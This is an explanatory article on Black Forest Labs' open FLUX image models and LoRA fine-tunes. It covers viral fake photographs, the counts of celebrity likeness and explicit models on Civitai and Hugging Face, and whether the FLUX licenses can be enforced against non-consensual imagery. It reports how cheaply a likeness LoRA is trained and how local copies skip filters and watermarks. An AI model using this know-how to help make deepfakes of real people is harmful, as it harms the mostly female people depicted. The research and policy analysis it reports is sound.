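# FLUX fine-tunes and LoRAs: fake photographs, deepfakes and explicit images made with Black Forest Labs' open models

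## What are FLUX fine-tunes and LoRAs, and why do their pictures pass as photographs?

FLUX is a family of AI models that turn written descriptions into images. Black Forest Labs, a German company, released the first of them in August 2024. Several FLUX models are free to download, and anyone who has one can train it on more pictures to teach it, for example, a painter's style or one person's face. This training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it produces, and the resulting model is called a fine-tune. Many people instead make a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small file of added weights that changes the original model's output. People share this file separately from the model. Fine-tunes and LoRAs are both called derivatives, and the model they start from is their base model.

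### The open releases

The founders of Black Forest Labs had earlier helped to create Stable Diffusion, the downloadable image model that brought this kind of home retraining to a wide public from 2022 on. At the launch of their own company, Black Forest Labs (2024) offered FLUX.1 in three variants. The strongest, [pro], ran only on the servers of the company and its partners. The other two, [dev] and [schnell], came as files to download. The main open releases since then are these:

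- 1 August 2024: FLUX.1, at 12 billion parameters (another word for weights), with [dev] and [schnell] open for download.
- 2025: FLUX.1 Kontext, for editing existing images. Black Forest Labs (2025) announced it on 29 May and promised an open version, which followed as Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Kontext [dev]*. The company advertises how well it keeps a character the same from scene to scene.
- 25 November 2025: FLUX.2 [dev], at 32 billion parameters, for generating images and editing them with the help of several reference pictures.
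- 15 January 2026: FLUX.2 [klein], a faster family in sizes of 4 and 9 billion parameters.
- 15 October 2026: FLUX 3 Image Klein, at 5.6 billion parameters, which runs in 8 GB of video memory.

That last figure matters more than it may seem to. In the code repository for the previous generation, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025), the company tells users that its standard script for [dev] needs a data-center graphics processor, though compressed versions run on high-end consumer cards. An 8 GB card is ordinary gaming hardware. In Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), the company reports that the new model makes a one-megapixel picture in under nine seconds on an RTX 4070, and that it beat larger open models in internal evaluations. The release includes a base version meant for fine-tuning, and LoRA training tools supported it from the first day. (The 8 GB is for making pictures.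 Training usually needs more.)

All of these models have open weights, meaning that anyone can download the parameters and run them on their own hardware, whatever the license says about use. License terms differ between releases. With hosted access, the model stays on a company's servers and users send it requests. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, describes the difference as one of oversight. The operator of a hosted model controls every exchange and can add a content filter, software that checks prompts or images and blocks prohibited ones. Someone with a local copy works without the developer's oversight, and nothing obliges them to run a filter. When the chatbot Grok began making images for paying users of X in August 2024, it relied on a Black Forest Labs model, according to CBS News' *A new AI tool creates hyperrealistic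 photos. Can you tell the difference?* Access to the model was hosted, so X could tighten the rules at any time.

Open weights also fall well short of full open source. The European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* entry records no list of data sources for FLUX.2 [dev]. Greenberg (2025) had to reconstruct FLUX.1's design from the code for *Demystifying Flux Architecture*, and notes that the company has not disclosed its dataset or training settings. Outsiders can therefore alter the models freely but cannot check which photographs, or whose, they were trained on.

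It is hard to say how many people alter the models. In its May 2025 announcement, Black Forest Labs said that FLUX.1 [dev] had been downloaded more than 30 million times and that 700 million images had been made through hosted access. The image figure leaves out pictures made on downloaded copies, which the company can't count because they don't pass through a hosting service's servers. The download figure may include the same person many times.

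### How a LoRA works

A FLUX model starts from random noise and turns it into a picture over a number of steps. As Greenberg explains, the training method (rectified flow) mixes a real image x₁ with noise x₀ in some proportion t, which gives x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁. The network learns to predict x₁ − x₀, the straight direction from the noise to the image. When a user asks for a picture, the network predicts that direction again at every step, from the half-finished image and an encoded version of the prompt, and the program moves the image a little way along it. (FLUX.1 does all this on a compressed representation and converts the result to pixels at the end.)

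The network is a transformer, a stack of blocks built largely from matrices of numbers. A full fine-tune can change all 12 billion of these numbers in FLUX.1. That takes a lot of memory, and each variant is as large as the original.

The cheaper route comes from research on language models. *LoRA* (2021) starts from a hypothesis: the change that a trained model needs for a new task is much simpler than the model itself. So the method leaves each original matrix W as it is and adds a correction to it. The model then runs on

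W + (α/r)BA

Training keeps W frozen and changes only the two thin matrices, B and A. The rank r is the length of each thin matrix's short side, and the constant α scales the correction. B starts as all zeros, so the correction is zero at first and training begins from exactly the base model.

In FLUX.1, for example, each token (a small patch of the image or a piece of the prompt) has 3,072 features, according to both Greenberg and the published code. The model contains square matrices of this size, for instance at the output of the attention layers in 19 of its 57 blocks. One such matrix has 3,072 × 3,072 = 9,437,184 weights. With a LoRA of rank 16, B has 3,072 × 16 = 49,152 entries, and A has 16 × 3,072, the same number. Together they add 98,304 weights, which is 1/96 of the original number, or about 1%.

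Multiplying B by A still produces a correction for each of the 9.4 million weights in W, but these corrections can't be arbitrary, because every row of the result is a mixture of the same 16 patterns. The method relies on 16 patterns being enough for a change such as making skin look less polished or drawing a particular face. Judging by the pictures, they are enough for FLUX.

LoRA files are small. The company XLabs published *flux-RealismLora*, a photorealism LoRA for FLUX.1 [dev], as a single 22.4 MB file. At two bytes per weight, the base model takes up about 24 GB, roughly a thousand times as much. A person can send the LoRA as an email attachment, and deleting the original listing does not remove copies already in circulation.

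LoRAs also take little computing power to train, because the computer only has to track adjustments to a small part of the model. According to Hawkins and colleagues, training a LoRA to reproduce one person takes as few as 20 images and about 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, which top consumer cards have.

Because a LoRA is added to W, people can remove it, swap it for another or stack several. *LoRA* calculates that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3, a 350 GB language model, need about 354 GB in total, compared with 35 TB for a hundred full copies. An image-maker can load one LoRA for the look of a phone camera and another for a face, and the model runs on W plus both corrections. The combination may not look good, because each maker trained against the base model alone. A user can also merge a LoRA into W permanently, which produces an ordinary model file that runs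 no slower than before.

### What people make, and where they share it

Most sharing happens on hosting platforms, where users upload and download models. Hugging Face hosts models for all sorts of tasks. When Hawkins and colleagues did their research, it held more than 1.2 million models, including over 50,000 for making images from text. By January 2025, almost 1,000 FLUX variants there had the tag "LoRA". Civitai concentrates on image generation and is popular with hobbyists. Its uploaders can label their models with searchable tags, which have included "Celebrity".

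Three kinds of derivative matter for fake photographs and sexual images. A photorealism derivative makes the output look more like ordinary photography and depicts nobody in particular. A likeness model reproduces the appearance of one identifiable person and is usually used to make deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic images of that person, sexual or not. Explicit derivatives are trained on sexual images and produce nudity or sex acts, often with people who do not exist. Someone who loads a likeness model alongside an explicit one can make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which covers sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without consent, including synthetic ones. The Oxford study identified tens of thousands of likeness models for Stable Diffusion and FLUX combined.

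The same technique has many uncontroversial uses. A shop can train a LoRA on a product and place it in any setting, an illustrator can train one on their own drawings, and an actor can agree to a likeness model for a film. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a user who trains on photographs of cows to get better pictures of livestock, and they list advertising, animation, architecture and education among the fields that use image models. Black Forest Labs markets its newest release partly to organizations that must keep their data on their own machines. Derivatives are hard to police because a LoRA of a consenting actor and a LoRA of a stranger are technically the same kind of file, and the weights don't record whether the person agreed.

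### The photographs of August 2024

Within days of the FLUX.1 launch, pictures of conference speakers who did not exist began to circulate. They were close-ups of men and women talking into microphones, with believable skin, hair and wrinkles. According to Global Biz Outlook's *A new open-source AI image generator called FLUX.1 takes on Midjourney*, they first appeared in a Reddit post devoted to AI images. The Decoder's *AI-generated TEDx speaker images look strikingly real* reported that many people at first thought the speakers were real.

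Global Biz Outlook credited these pictures to FLUX.1, while The Decoder traced its TEDx speakers to FLUX.1 [dev] with a LoRA that enhanced photorealism, run in the program ComfyUI with no editing afterwards. The two outlets seem to be describing the same batch, and if so, The Decoder's more detailed account is more credible. Foley, in *Viral Flux AI images look terrifyingly real*, attributed the wave of images to XLabs' LoRA and found the results almost impossible to tell from photographs "at a quick glance". The dates are consistent with this, since Gülen (2024), in *We tried Flux Realism LoRA and it's 8/10*, reproduced a post from 8 August, one week after the launch, that compared FLUX images from before and after the realism LoRA.

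So the most famous "FLUX photographs" were very probably made with a derivative. The maker of a different LoRA has a plausible account of what such a derivative contributes. *Boreal-FD* is an early experimental LoRA trained on pictures of "boring reality", and its maker argues that FLUX.1 [dev] favors blurred backgrounds and subjects posed in the center of the frame, which hides how much else the model could depict. On that account, a realism LoRA removes this default style rather than teaching the model much that is new. This is one hobbyist's interpretation, not an experimental result, but it would explain how a 22 MB file could make such a visible difference.

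The base model was already convincing without such help, judging by a comparison that CBS News published the same summer, which mentions no LoRA. Its journalists showed readers four images of women. One was a real photograph from a Samsung phone, and the journalists had generated the other three in FLUX using that photograph as a reference. The generated images lacked the uncannily smooth skin typical of earlier tools, but well-known buildings in the background were in the wrong places, which a viewer who doesn't know the city would miss. The comparison is limited evidence because it involved only four pictures, CBS News didn't say how many readers guessed right, and the fakes could draw on a real photograph for their composition. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, was not much struck by the realism. "That was inevitable," he told CBS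 News. He was worried about the guardrails, since anyone could download the code and change it.

People spot AI images more reliably in tests than the viral episodes suggest. In research led by Matthew Groh, which Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes?* summarizes, people told real images from AI-made ones in about five cases out of six. That figure is for AI images in general, though, and doesn't show how well people would do with images from FLUX and a realism LoRA. The participants also knew that some of the images were fake. Someone scrolling past a picture of a conference speaker has no such warning and looks for only a second or two. If the speaker is invented, there is also no real face to compare the picture with.

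### From a picture back to a model

Even viewers who are sure a picture is synthetic can rarely tell which model made it. The two main ways to record an image's origin are signed metadata, which is stored in the image file and follows a standard such as C2PA, and an invisible watermark, which is a faint pattern in the pixels that software can detect. In the repository for its open FLUX.2 models, Black Forest Labs offers the watermark as an option and recommends C2PA or similar metadata. Both depend on the person running the model, and someone who wants to deceive has good reason to skip them. Even when metadata is added, a screenshot doesn't preserve it, and many websites remove it on upload.

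A LoRA makes the question even harder to answer. The pixels of the finished image contain no list of the files used to make it, and a dozen LoRAs for the same celebrity may produce much the same face. Reporters could name the model, the LoRA and the program behind the TEDx speaker images, presumably because enthusiasts were sharing their methods openly, which someone who makes a sexual image of a classmate will not do.

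For this reason, research on misuse tends to start with the models rather than the images. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, and examined the models offered for download, which uploaders usually name after the person they depict.

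## How much are FLUX derivatives used to depict real people without consent?

At the end of 2024, about a third of the reasonably popular FLUX LoRAs on Civitai reproduced a real, identifiable person, according to Hawkins and colleagues, and almost all of these people were women. Two other large studies of Civitai cover the same period, but neither reports FLUX results separately in its main analysis. All three teams collected their data before Civitai banned likeness models in May 2025.

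### The Oxford counts

In the first of two counts, Hawkins and colleagues collected every Civitai model tagged "Celebrity", whatever its base model. There were 34,439, four in five of them LoRAs, and users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. Half of the 2,804 accounts that had posted these models had posted only one each, so the other half had posted about 96% of the total. One account had posted 975. Tips can't have been much of a motive, because all the makers together had received about $1,500 in the site's virtual currency, or roughly four cents per model.

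The second count separates FLUX from Stable Diffusion. The researchers searched Civitai and Hugging Face for image models with "Flux", "Stable Diffusion" or "SD" in their names. They dropped models with fewer than 250 downloads on Civitai or fewer than 10 a month on Hugging Face, and on Civitai they kept only LoRAs. They labelled the remaining 15,349 variants by hand. A variant counted as a likeness model if its name or description pointed to an identifiable person, even indirectly through a film role. They excluded cartoon versions.

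| | FLUX | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| LoRAs examined on Civitai | 3,072 | 7,119 |
| Likeness models among them | 1,085 (35%) | 799 (11%) |
| Downloads of those likeness models | 721,705 | 759,049 |
| Variants examined on Hugging Face | 1,286 | 3,872 |
| Likeness models among them | 186 (14.5%) | 11 (0.3%) |
| Share of likeness models depicting women, both sites | 97% | 95% |

Likeness models made up 35% of the FLUX LoRAs on Civitai but only 21% of the downloads. They averaged about 665 downloads, half as many as the other FLUX LoRAs counted, presumably because each one interests only people who want that particular face.

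The share of likeness models among new FLUX LoRAs rose through the autumn and reached 44.3% in December 2024. The December figure may be too high, because a LoRA needed 250 downloads to be counted, and those released that month had only a few weeks to reach that number before the researchers submitted their paper in January 2025. If celebrity LoRAs find their first users faster than, say, architectural styles do, they would be overrepresented in the December count.

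The absence of consent is also an inference. The researchers found no mention of consent in any of the Hugging Face model descriptions they examined, and no sign of it elsewhere. The inference seems safe for more than a thousand models of mostly well-known women.

### The comparison with Stable Diffusion

The search method casts doubt on the size of the gap in the table, which suggests that people who make FLUX LoRAs are three times as likely to make a likeness model as people who work with Stable Diffusion. The second count misses, for example, a Stable Diffusion LoRA named after an actress if "SD" isn't in the title. Such omissions must be common, because the Civitai likeness models in the second count have about 1.5 million downloads, a tenth of the 14.9 million in the first, and much of the difference probably comes from Stable Diffusion, the leading open family until August 2024.

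The University of Zurich study *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) provides a better measure, drawing on records of more than 40 million images and 231,252 models that users had posted on Civitai since late 2022. The models included 221,304 adapters (LoRAs and similar add-ons), of which 33,804, or 15%, had a "person of interest" flag, which marks models of identifiable people. The Oxford researchers used a different label and found almost the same number of likeness models, which makes the count more credible.

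Likeness models were probably unusually common among FLUX derivatives, at 35% compared with 15% for the whole site. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the Oxford figure leaves out models with few downloads and FLUX LoRAs without "Flux" in the name, but these omissions probably don't explain the whole gap.

Hawkins and colleagues think FLUX also increased the total number of likeness models. Uploads tagged "Celebrity" jumped in August 2024, the month FLUX.1 was released, and they call the release a "seminal moment". The explanation is plausible, since FLUX produced better pictures and people could adapt it cheaply, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. The monthly figures combine all base models, so they don't show how much of the jump consisted of FLUX LoRAs. Because so few accounts made most of the uploads, a handful of prolific makers could also have caused much of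 the jump by remaking their old models for FLUX. In that case, the number of models would grow faster than the number of people depicted.

The study's figures for the effort involved (20 images, 24 GB of memory and 15 minutes) also need qualifying, because the researchers didn't train any models themselves. The figure of 20 images comes from uploaders' descriptions and a guide on Civitai, and some of the most popular models used about 200. The time and memory figures come from a video tutorial, whose maker had an incentive to make the job sound quick. The researchers didn't test how good a model trained this way would be.

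Hawkins worked at Google DeepMind during the research, as the paper discloses, and Google's closed image models compete with FLUX. The team also published its code for collecting the data. A company's interest is unlikely to have biased the counts much, though it could more easily have influenced the policy conclusions.

### Who the models depict

Judging by the names, 1,233 of the 1,271 FLUX likeness models on the two sites depicted women. Hawkins and colleagues didn't break the FLUX subjects down any further, so the remaining figures cover Civitai as a whole. Of the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models, 97 depicted a woman, one a man and two mixed groups. Forty-six of the subjects worked in film or television, 25 in music and 14 in pornography, and 13 were internet personalities.

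Wagner and Cetinic looked at far more models. They had three language models identify the people from file names and tags, kept the cases where the answers largely agreed, and counted each person once, which gave a list of 8,243 people. Actors were the largest group for both sexes, followed by adult performers among women and public figures among men. Athletes were also common, perhaps because of the 2024 Olympics.

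Both methods are better at identifying famous people, since a web search or a language model can recognize an actress but not somebody's colleague. Still, some targets seem to be less prominent. More than 1,000 of the "Celebrity" models had an Instagram tag, and one of the women depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there. In 2023, before FLUX existed, 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* described a paid request on Civitai for a model of a private person with no significant online presence.

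Outside the model-sharing sites, targets are not always restricted to celebrities. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studies AI-made nude images on a board of the anonymous forum 4chan. It contrasts the board with MrDeepFakes, a well-known site for sexual deepfakes that allowed only celebrities as targets. The 4chan board ran mainly on anonymous requests and had no explicit rule about who could be targeted.

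### How many of the models serve to make sexual images?

Nobody knows. Hawkins and colleagues did not generate images, so they had to infer sexual purposes from the models' names, tags and descriptions, which uploaders had good reason to keep free of sexual content. At the time, Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people but allowed models that could produce them, so a maker who posted only non-sexual sample images was within the rules.

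Tags are weak evidence of how many models are meant for sexual use. Among the "Celebrity" models, 14.5% had the tag "sexy" and 0.1% had the tag "nsfw" (not safe for work). It is unclear which figure is closer to the true share, which could be well above both. Some makers were more open about sexual content. One described a model of a porn actress as "trained by nsfw dataset" and warned that its pictures would tend to be nsfw.

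The researchers classified 208 FLUX variants as sexual. Of these, 130 were also likeness models, all of women who appear in adult films, and many had a hint such as "(18+)" in the title. The researchers put these in the sexual category because of the women's profession, which is a reasonable guess about how people will use the models. Appearing in adult films does not mean a woman has agreed to a model of herself. The other 1,141 FLUX likeness models had no such marker.

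Even a likeness model without such a marker can produce NCII when combined with an explicit derivative, and explicit derivatives were easy to find. On Hugging Face, 44 FLUX variants in the sexual category together had 291,000 downloads a month, about an eighth of all downloads of the FLUX variants in the study. People combine the files on their own computers, so researchers cannot count the results. Tests can still show what openly available tools can do. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that when the watchdog AI Forensics tried nine leading image tools on Hugging Face, seven would undress a woman.

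Wagner and Cetinic found that on Civitai, where people shared these models, the proportion of newly posted images that the site rated not safe for work rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. This category covers more than explicit images. It seems to include everything above the mildest rating, and the next rating up covers revealing clothes and light gore. The images also come from all base models, and many show anime characters or invented people. The trend shows that sexualized pictures became the norm on the site, but not how many of them depicted real people.

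The same study found that sexual content can also enter a likeness model through the picture captions needed for training. Many LoRA makers use a program to write these captions, and the most widely used programs take their vocabulary from an anime image board with many sexual tags. Among the likeness models whose captions the researchers could trace, 42.6% contained terms from that vocabulary. The terms often describe only hair or clothing, so their presence doesn't mean that the photographs were sexual.

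### Paid requests

The market for sexual models on Civitai is older than FLUX. 404 Media's *Inside the AI Porn Marketplace Where Everything and Everyone Is for Sale*, from 2023, described thousands of pornographic models trained on pictures of real people that had been taken from the web without their consent. Later that year Civitai introduced "bounties", which let users describe a model or image they want and offer a reward in the site's currency to whoever makes it.

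For *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) collected all 4,847 public bounties from October 2023 to January 2025. About 61% were requests for a LoRA and 30% were requests for finished images.

The researchers confirmed 323 requests for real people, or 7% of this market. A language model made the first selection, and a person checked every hit. Women were the targets of 290 requests, or 90%. Only 24 of the 323 were openly sexual, but that number is probably too low. The language model would not process very explicit pictures, so it searched only the titles and descriptions of bounties with adult images and would have missed any request that identified its target by photograph alone. Makers could also answer an innocent-looking request with explicit material.

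Civitai used a notice on such bounties to state that only work-safe images of the person were allowed and to explain how that person could request removal. The notice appeared on 85.6% of non-sexual requests for real people but only 58.3% of sexual ones.

In four cases, the target was supposedly the requester or the requester's spouse. One man said the woman in his sample pictures was his wife, but only after other users questioned the ethics of his request. Nobody on the site could check whether this was true, and the woman took no part in the exchange.

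FLUX came out ten months into the period that the bounty study covers, and the study combines results for all base models. The results are therefore evidence of what people wanted from LoRAs in general.

### Forums, fake accounts and fraud

Since Civitai's ban, researchers have studied the trade on sites with fewer rules. *It Takes a Forum* (Butler, 2026) analyzed about 282,000 comments on 4chan and 78,000 posts on Reddit from June to November 2025. 4chan users shared 156 LoRA files for 141 female celebrities. Reddit users, who tended to have less technical skill, linked to 54 commercial "nudification" services, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a nude and require no knowledge of LoRAs. LoRAs therefore account for only part of the supply of NCII, and FLUX LoRAs for an even smaller part.

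4chan's main board for these requests closed in May 2026. Some of the interest then seems to have moved to the site's technology board, judging by *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn*, an analysis from Open Measures. It counted more than 36,000 posts on that board about AI image-making between late May and early September 2026, many of them harmless. Users shared dozens of guides to running models at home. The guides rarely mentioned sexual images of real people, but people who wanted to make such images regularly appeared in the replies.

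Neither of these counts is specific to FLUX, and the same problem affects news reports on individual cases, which seldom identify the model. Three reports from late 2026 show the range:

- In September, the New York district attorney seized 12 websites with sexual deepfakes of about 1,200 people, according to gen-ai.news' *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (2026).
- In October, gen-ai.news' *Nobody is safe from celebrity AI deepfakes* (2026) described an Instagram account that impersonated an actress. It had a verification badge and over a million followers, and it posted an AI image of her in a T-shirt with a message about an ex shortly after news of her divorce.
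- In December, IBTimes UK's *Olympic Stars Eileen Gu and Mikaela Shiffrin Targeted by Deepfake Porn* (2026) covered fake accounts of women athletes that led visitors to OnlyFans, a subscription site known for sexual content.

Any of these could involve FLUX, but none can be counted as a FLUX case without evidence of which model produced the pictures. There is firmer evidence linking FLUX to invented personas. The video tutorial that Hawkins and colleagues cite for the 15-minute figure teaches viewers to train a FLUX LoRA and has "AI influencer" in its title. A LoRA suits this purpose because it keeps a face the same across hundreds of posts. When the face is invented, the deception harms followers and customers, but a LoRA trained on a real woman's photographs also makes her the face of an account she may never hear about.

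### Effects on the people depicted

Evidence about the victims rarely distinguishes between models either. Hawkins and colleagues cite surveys in which 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and 13% of British teenagers had some experience of nude deepfakes. These figures measure how familiar teenagers are with the problem. The number of victims must be smaller, since many who have heard of such an image are not in one.

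For some victims, the images are part of a wider pattern of abuse. Kevin Butler, who wrote the forum study, sees "a strong link" between NCII and domestic violence, according to the University of Florida's *Tracing the online networks behind AI-generated nude images* (2026). An abusive partner is also likely to have the few dozen photographs needed to train a likeness model.

Wagner and Cetinic write that the consequences of pornographic deepfakes range from a minor nuisance to suicide or murder, depending on the victim's circumstances and culture. For the worst outcomes, they cite a paper on sextortion (blackmail with sexual images) and a news report about a father who shot his teenage daughter over her TikTok videos. Neither source is about deepfakes. They make it plausible that a fake could lead to suicide or murder where people believe it is real, but they don't show how often this happens.

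The same paper notes that many of the people on Civitai's "celebrity" lists were lesser-known YouTubers and Instagram users, who may not be able to pay for help getting images removed. A likeness model makes removal harder, because anyone with a copy of the file can replace a deleted picture the same day.

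## What do the FLUX licenses forbid, and can Black Forest Labs enforce them?

The newer FLUX licenses forbid non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Black Forest Labs can plausibly enforce that rule against a business it can identify, but it has little power over a private person who has downloaded a model. Some of the open models have a license that sets no limits on use, so misusing them doesn't breach it.

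### How the terms changed

| Model | License | Terms on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [schnell], 2024 | Apache 2.0 | None |
| FLUX.1 [dev], 2024 | FLUX.1 [dev] Non-Commercial License | No illegal use, no violation of other people's rights |
| FLUX.1 Krea [dev], 2025 | FLUX.1 [dev] Non-Commercial License, later version | Users must filter or review pictures |
| FLUX.2 [dev], 2025 | FLUX [dev] Non-Commercial License v2.0 | No unlawful or infringing use, filters required |
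| FLUX.2 [klein] 9B, 2026 | FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1 | Users must filter or review pictures; explicit bans on NCII and on violating publicity rights |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 4B, 2026 | Apache 2.0 | None |
| FLUX 3 Image Klein, 2026 | FLUX Kommunity License | Not described in the announcement |

Apache 2.0, a standard software license, lets anyone use, change, share and sell the model, as long as they pass on the license text and certain notices.

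The company wrote its own terms for the [dev] models, and the first version mainly restricted commercial use. Under Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev] Non-Commercial License*, people could use, alter and share the model for free as long as they earned nothing from it. The license also banned military use, surveillance and biometric processing, but it had no clause on sexual images or deepfakes. Someone who made them broke the license only if they also broke a law or violated another person's rights. The model card, the description that accompanies a download, was more specific. A copy, FriendliAI's *FLUX.1 [dev]*, lists "non-consensual nudity" among the prohibited uses. Whether the card was part of the contract is debatable, because the license includes "the Documentation" in the agreement without defining the term.

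The 2024 terms still matter because the FLUX likeness models that Hawkins and colleagues counted at the end of that year, apart from any built on [schnell], date from when those terms applied. Changes to the license are binding only if both sides sign them, so Black Forest Labs can't add a ban on NCII for existing users just by publishing a stricter version, though it can end the license by giving notice.

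Black Forest Labs added a duty to filter in 2025. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, the card for a model developed with Krea AI, users must run filters or review the pictures by hand. In its code repository, Black Forest Labs lists Kontext [dev] under the same license, so the duty presumably applied to that model too. Paying businesses had the same choice under Black Forest Labs' *Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2025), dated 26 June.

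When Black Forest Labs released FLUX 3 Image Klein in October 2026, it named its newest license, the Kommunity License, without explaining it. Le Fil IA's *Black Forest Labs lance FLUX 3 Action* (2026), a machine-written news item from September 2026, describes the Kommunity License for a robot-control model as non-commercial. That is plausible, since Black Forest Labs sells commercial licenses to businesses that want to run FLUX 3 Image Klein themselves. Neither the announcement nor the news item mentions whether the new license keeps the ban on NCII, an important omission because the model runs on ordinary gaming hardware.

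### What version 2.1 requires

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* accompanies a copy of FLUX.2 [klein] 9B that a user uploaded to Hugging Face, though in late November 2026 the company still listed v2.0 in its index of legal documents. Under v2.1, anyone who downloads, uses or shares the model accepts the terms, and every restriction also applies to derivatives. Derivatives include any "work based on the FLUX Model", which is broad enough to cover a LoRA. Anyone who shares a derivative must include the license and a notice that they have modified the model. People who download the derivative receive their rights directly from Black Forest Labs and owe the company the same duties as the maker.

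The filtering clause requires users either to run a content filter against unlawful or infringing material or to make sure that pictures are reviewed before anyone shares them, publicly or privately. The clause doesn't specify who must review them, so the maker of an abusive picture could claim to have reviewed it. Someone who shares none of their pictures can run the model without a filter and still comply with this clause.

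They would still break the license by making NCII, because the ban covers generating it as well as sharing it. The license lists NCII as an example of "unlawful content", which most naturally means that the company treats all NCII as unlawful. However, a defendant could argue that the clause doesn't cover images that are legal to make where they live.

Users also may not violate other people's legal rights, including the right of publicity, which gives people control over commercial use of their name and face, and "digital replica" rights, which protect them against realistic computer-made copies. These rights vary from place to place, so a free, non-sexual model that reproduces an actress's likeness may breach the license in one country but not in another.

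It is less clear whether the license forbids explicit derivatives that depict nobody real. It doesn't ban pornography, but it has said since 2024 that users may not "enable functionality disabled by FLUX Model". The company trains its newer models to suppress certain concepts as a precaution against NCII, so a LoRA that restores those concepts arguably breaks the rule, whoever appears in the pictures.

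Some breaches don't involve consent and may be easier to prove. A non-commercial user may not receive any direct or indirect payment from using the model or a derivative. The 2024 license had a similar rule, so anyone who made a FLUX.1 [dev] LoRA for one of the paid Civitai requests that Ghosh and colleagues studied probably broke it, whatever the LoRA depicted. The rules on selling finished pictures are less clear. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev]*, the original model card, allows commercial use of the pictures, and so does v2.1, but v2.1 also excludes "revenue-generating activity" from the permitted uses of the model. It is therefore unclear whether a fake influencer account that sells subscriptions would break the license.

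Any breach ends the license automatically, without a warning or a court ruling. The user must then stop using and sharing the model and its derivatives, although the files keep working. The license gives no rights to anyone outside the agreement, so a woman can't sue under it even when the breach is a fake nude of her. But if she sues Black Forest Labs over the image, the user who made it must cover the company's losses.

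### The Usage Policy and the Apache models

A separate document, Black Forest Labs' *Usage Policy* (2026), is stricter. It forbids using FLUX to make realistic sexual, intimate or degrading images of a real person, even legal ones, without that person's "verified, documented, and informed consent". The man on Civitai who said the woman in his pictures was his wife would not have met this standard. The policy also forbids pictures that falsely represent people or events in a way likely to deceive a reasonable viewer, unless the maker discloses this, and it prohibits removing watermarks.

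By its own terms, the policy covers everyone who uses a FLUX model or a modified version of one. Black Forest Labs probably can't bind all of them just by publishing the policy on its website. A contract normally requires both sides to agree, and someone who gets the weights from a third party may never have seen the policy. Version 2.1 of the license doesn't mention the policy, and one clause makes the license "together with the documentation" the entire agreement on its subject. The company could argue that the policy counts as documentation, but that argument would be weak because the policy is a set of rules in a separate document.

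The argument is weaker still for models under Apache 2.0. That license gives recipients permanent permission to use and modify the weights for any purpose, so they don't need to accept further conditions. A defendant would surely quote Black Forest Labs' *Can I use the API for a commercial application?* (2026), which describes [klein] 4B as "fully open, no restrictions", although the phrase appears in a table about commercial use.

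The policy is more likely to bind people who also have an account with the company, because it adds to the terms they accepted and covers use outside the company's services. Black Forest Labs could close their account, but they would still have the weights.

### One LoRA, from uploader to private user

Suppose someone downloads FLUX.2 [klein] 9B, trains a LoRA on explicit images and a woman's Instagram photographs, and uploads the LoRA to a hosting platform under a false name. A stranger downloads it and uses it at home to make nude pictures of her.

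The license binds the uploader, who accepted it by downloading the model and broke it no later than the first nude test picture. Nobody else can detect the breach until the upload, and then only by recognizing the woman or noticing a revealing tag. She may never have heard of the site. Only Black Forest Labs can sue under the license, and it would first have to learn the uploader's identity from the platform, which may have only a throwaway email address. The license specifies Delaware law but doesn't name a court, so suing someone abroad could begin with a dispute over where to bring the case.

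The company would also have trouble with the claim itself. Damages for breach of contract usually depend on the claimant's loss, and it is hard to say what a company loses when someone misuses a model it gives away. Copyright might offer stronger remedies, but it may not cover model weights, since a training program sets them rather than a person. The LoRA file also contains only the two thin matrices, B and A, and none of the base model's weights, which makes it harder to show that the upload copies the company's work. An injunction, a court order to stop sharing the file, would help the woman more than damages, which would go to Black Forest Labs.

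The hosting platform is easier to reach, but it is debatable whether the license binds it. Under the license, distribution includes making a derivative available "by any means", which seems to cover hosting, but the platform could argue that its users do the distributing. This may matter little in practice, because the platform can delete the file under its own rules after a complaint from the company or the woman herself. Deletion stops new downloads from that page but leaves existing copies in circulation.

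Someone running a LoRA at home needs the base model, and accepts its license by using it. The European Open Source AI Index lists the official FLUX.2 [dev] weights as gated on Hugging Face, so people must log in and accept conditions before downloading them. This may make some users aware of the terms, but the license lets people share copies, and those copies don't have to be gated.

Black Forest Labs can't see what happens once both files are on the stranger's computer. The free license doesn't require users to report anything, and the model can run offline. Even if the company found the stranger and won in court, v2.1 wouldn't require the stranger to delete the model or any pictures already made. It requires someone whose license has ended to stop using the model.

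Anyone who reposts the pictures without having used the model isn't bound by its license, since pictures don't count as derivatives. By then the woman needs the pictures taken down, and perhaps compensation from the people responsible, but only the law or a website's own rules can give her a right to either. If the uploader had chosen [klein] 4B instead, none of these people would have broken the model's license.

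### What Black Forest Labs does about breaches

Black Forest Labs calls its licenses "enforceable" in *Capable, Open, and Safe*, a February 2026 post. The company says it monitors its hosted services and the open developer community for patterns of misuse, and sends takedown requests to websites, services and businesses that misuse its models. It may also ban users or developers who violate its policies, and it accepts reports from the public by email.

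The post doesn't give the number of takedown requests the company has sent, the proportion that succeeded or the number of people banned. The company describes itself as a small team and credits its founders with open models that have more than 400 million downloads in total, so it can hardly check every derivative by hand.

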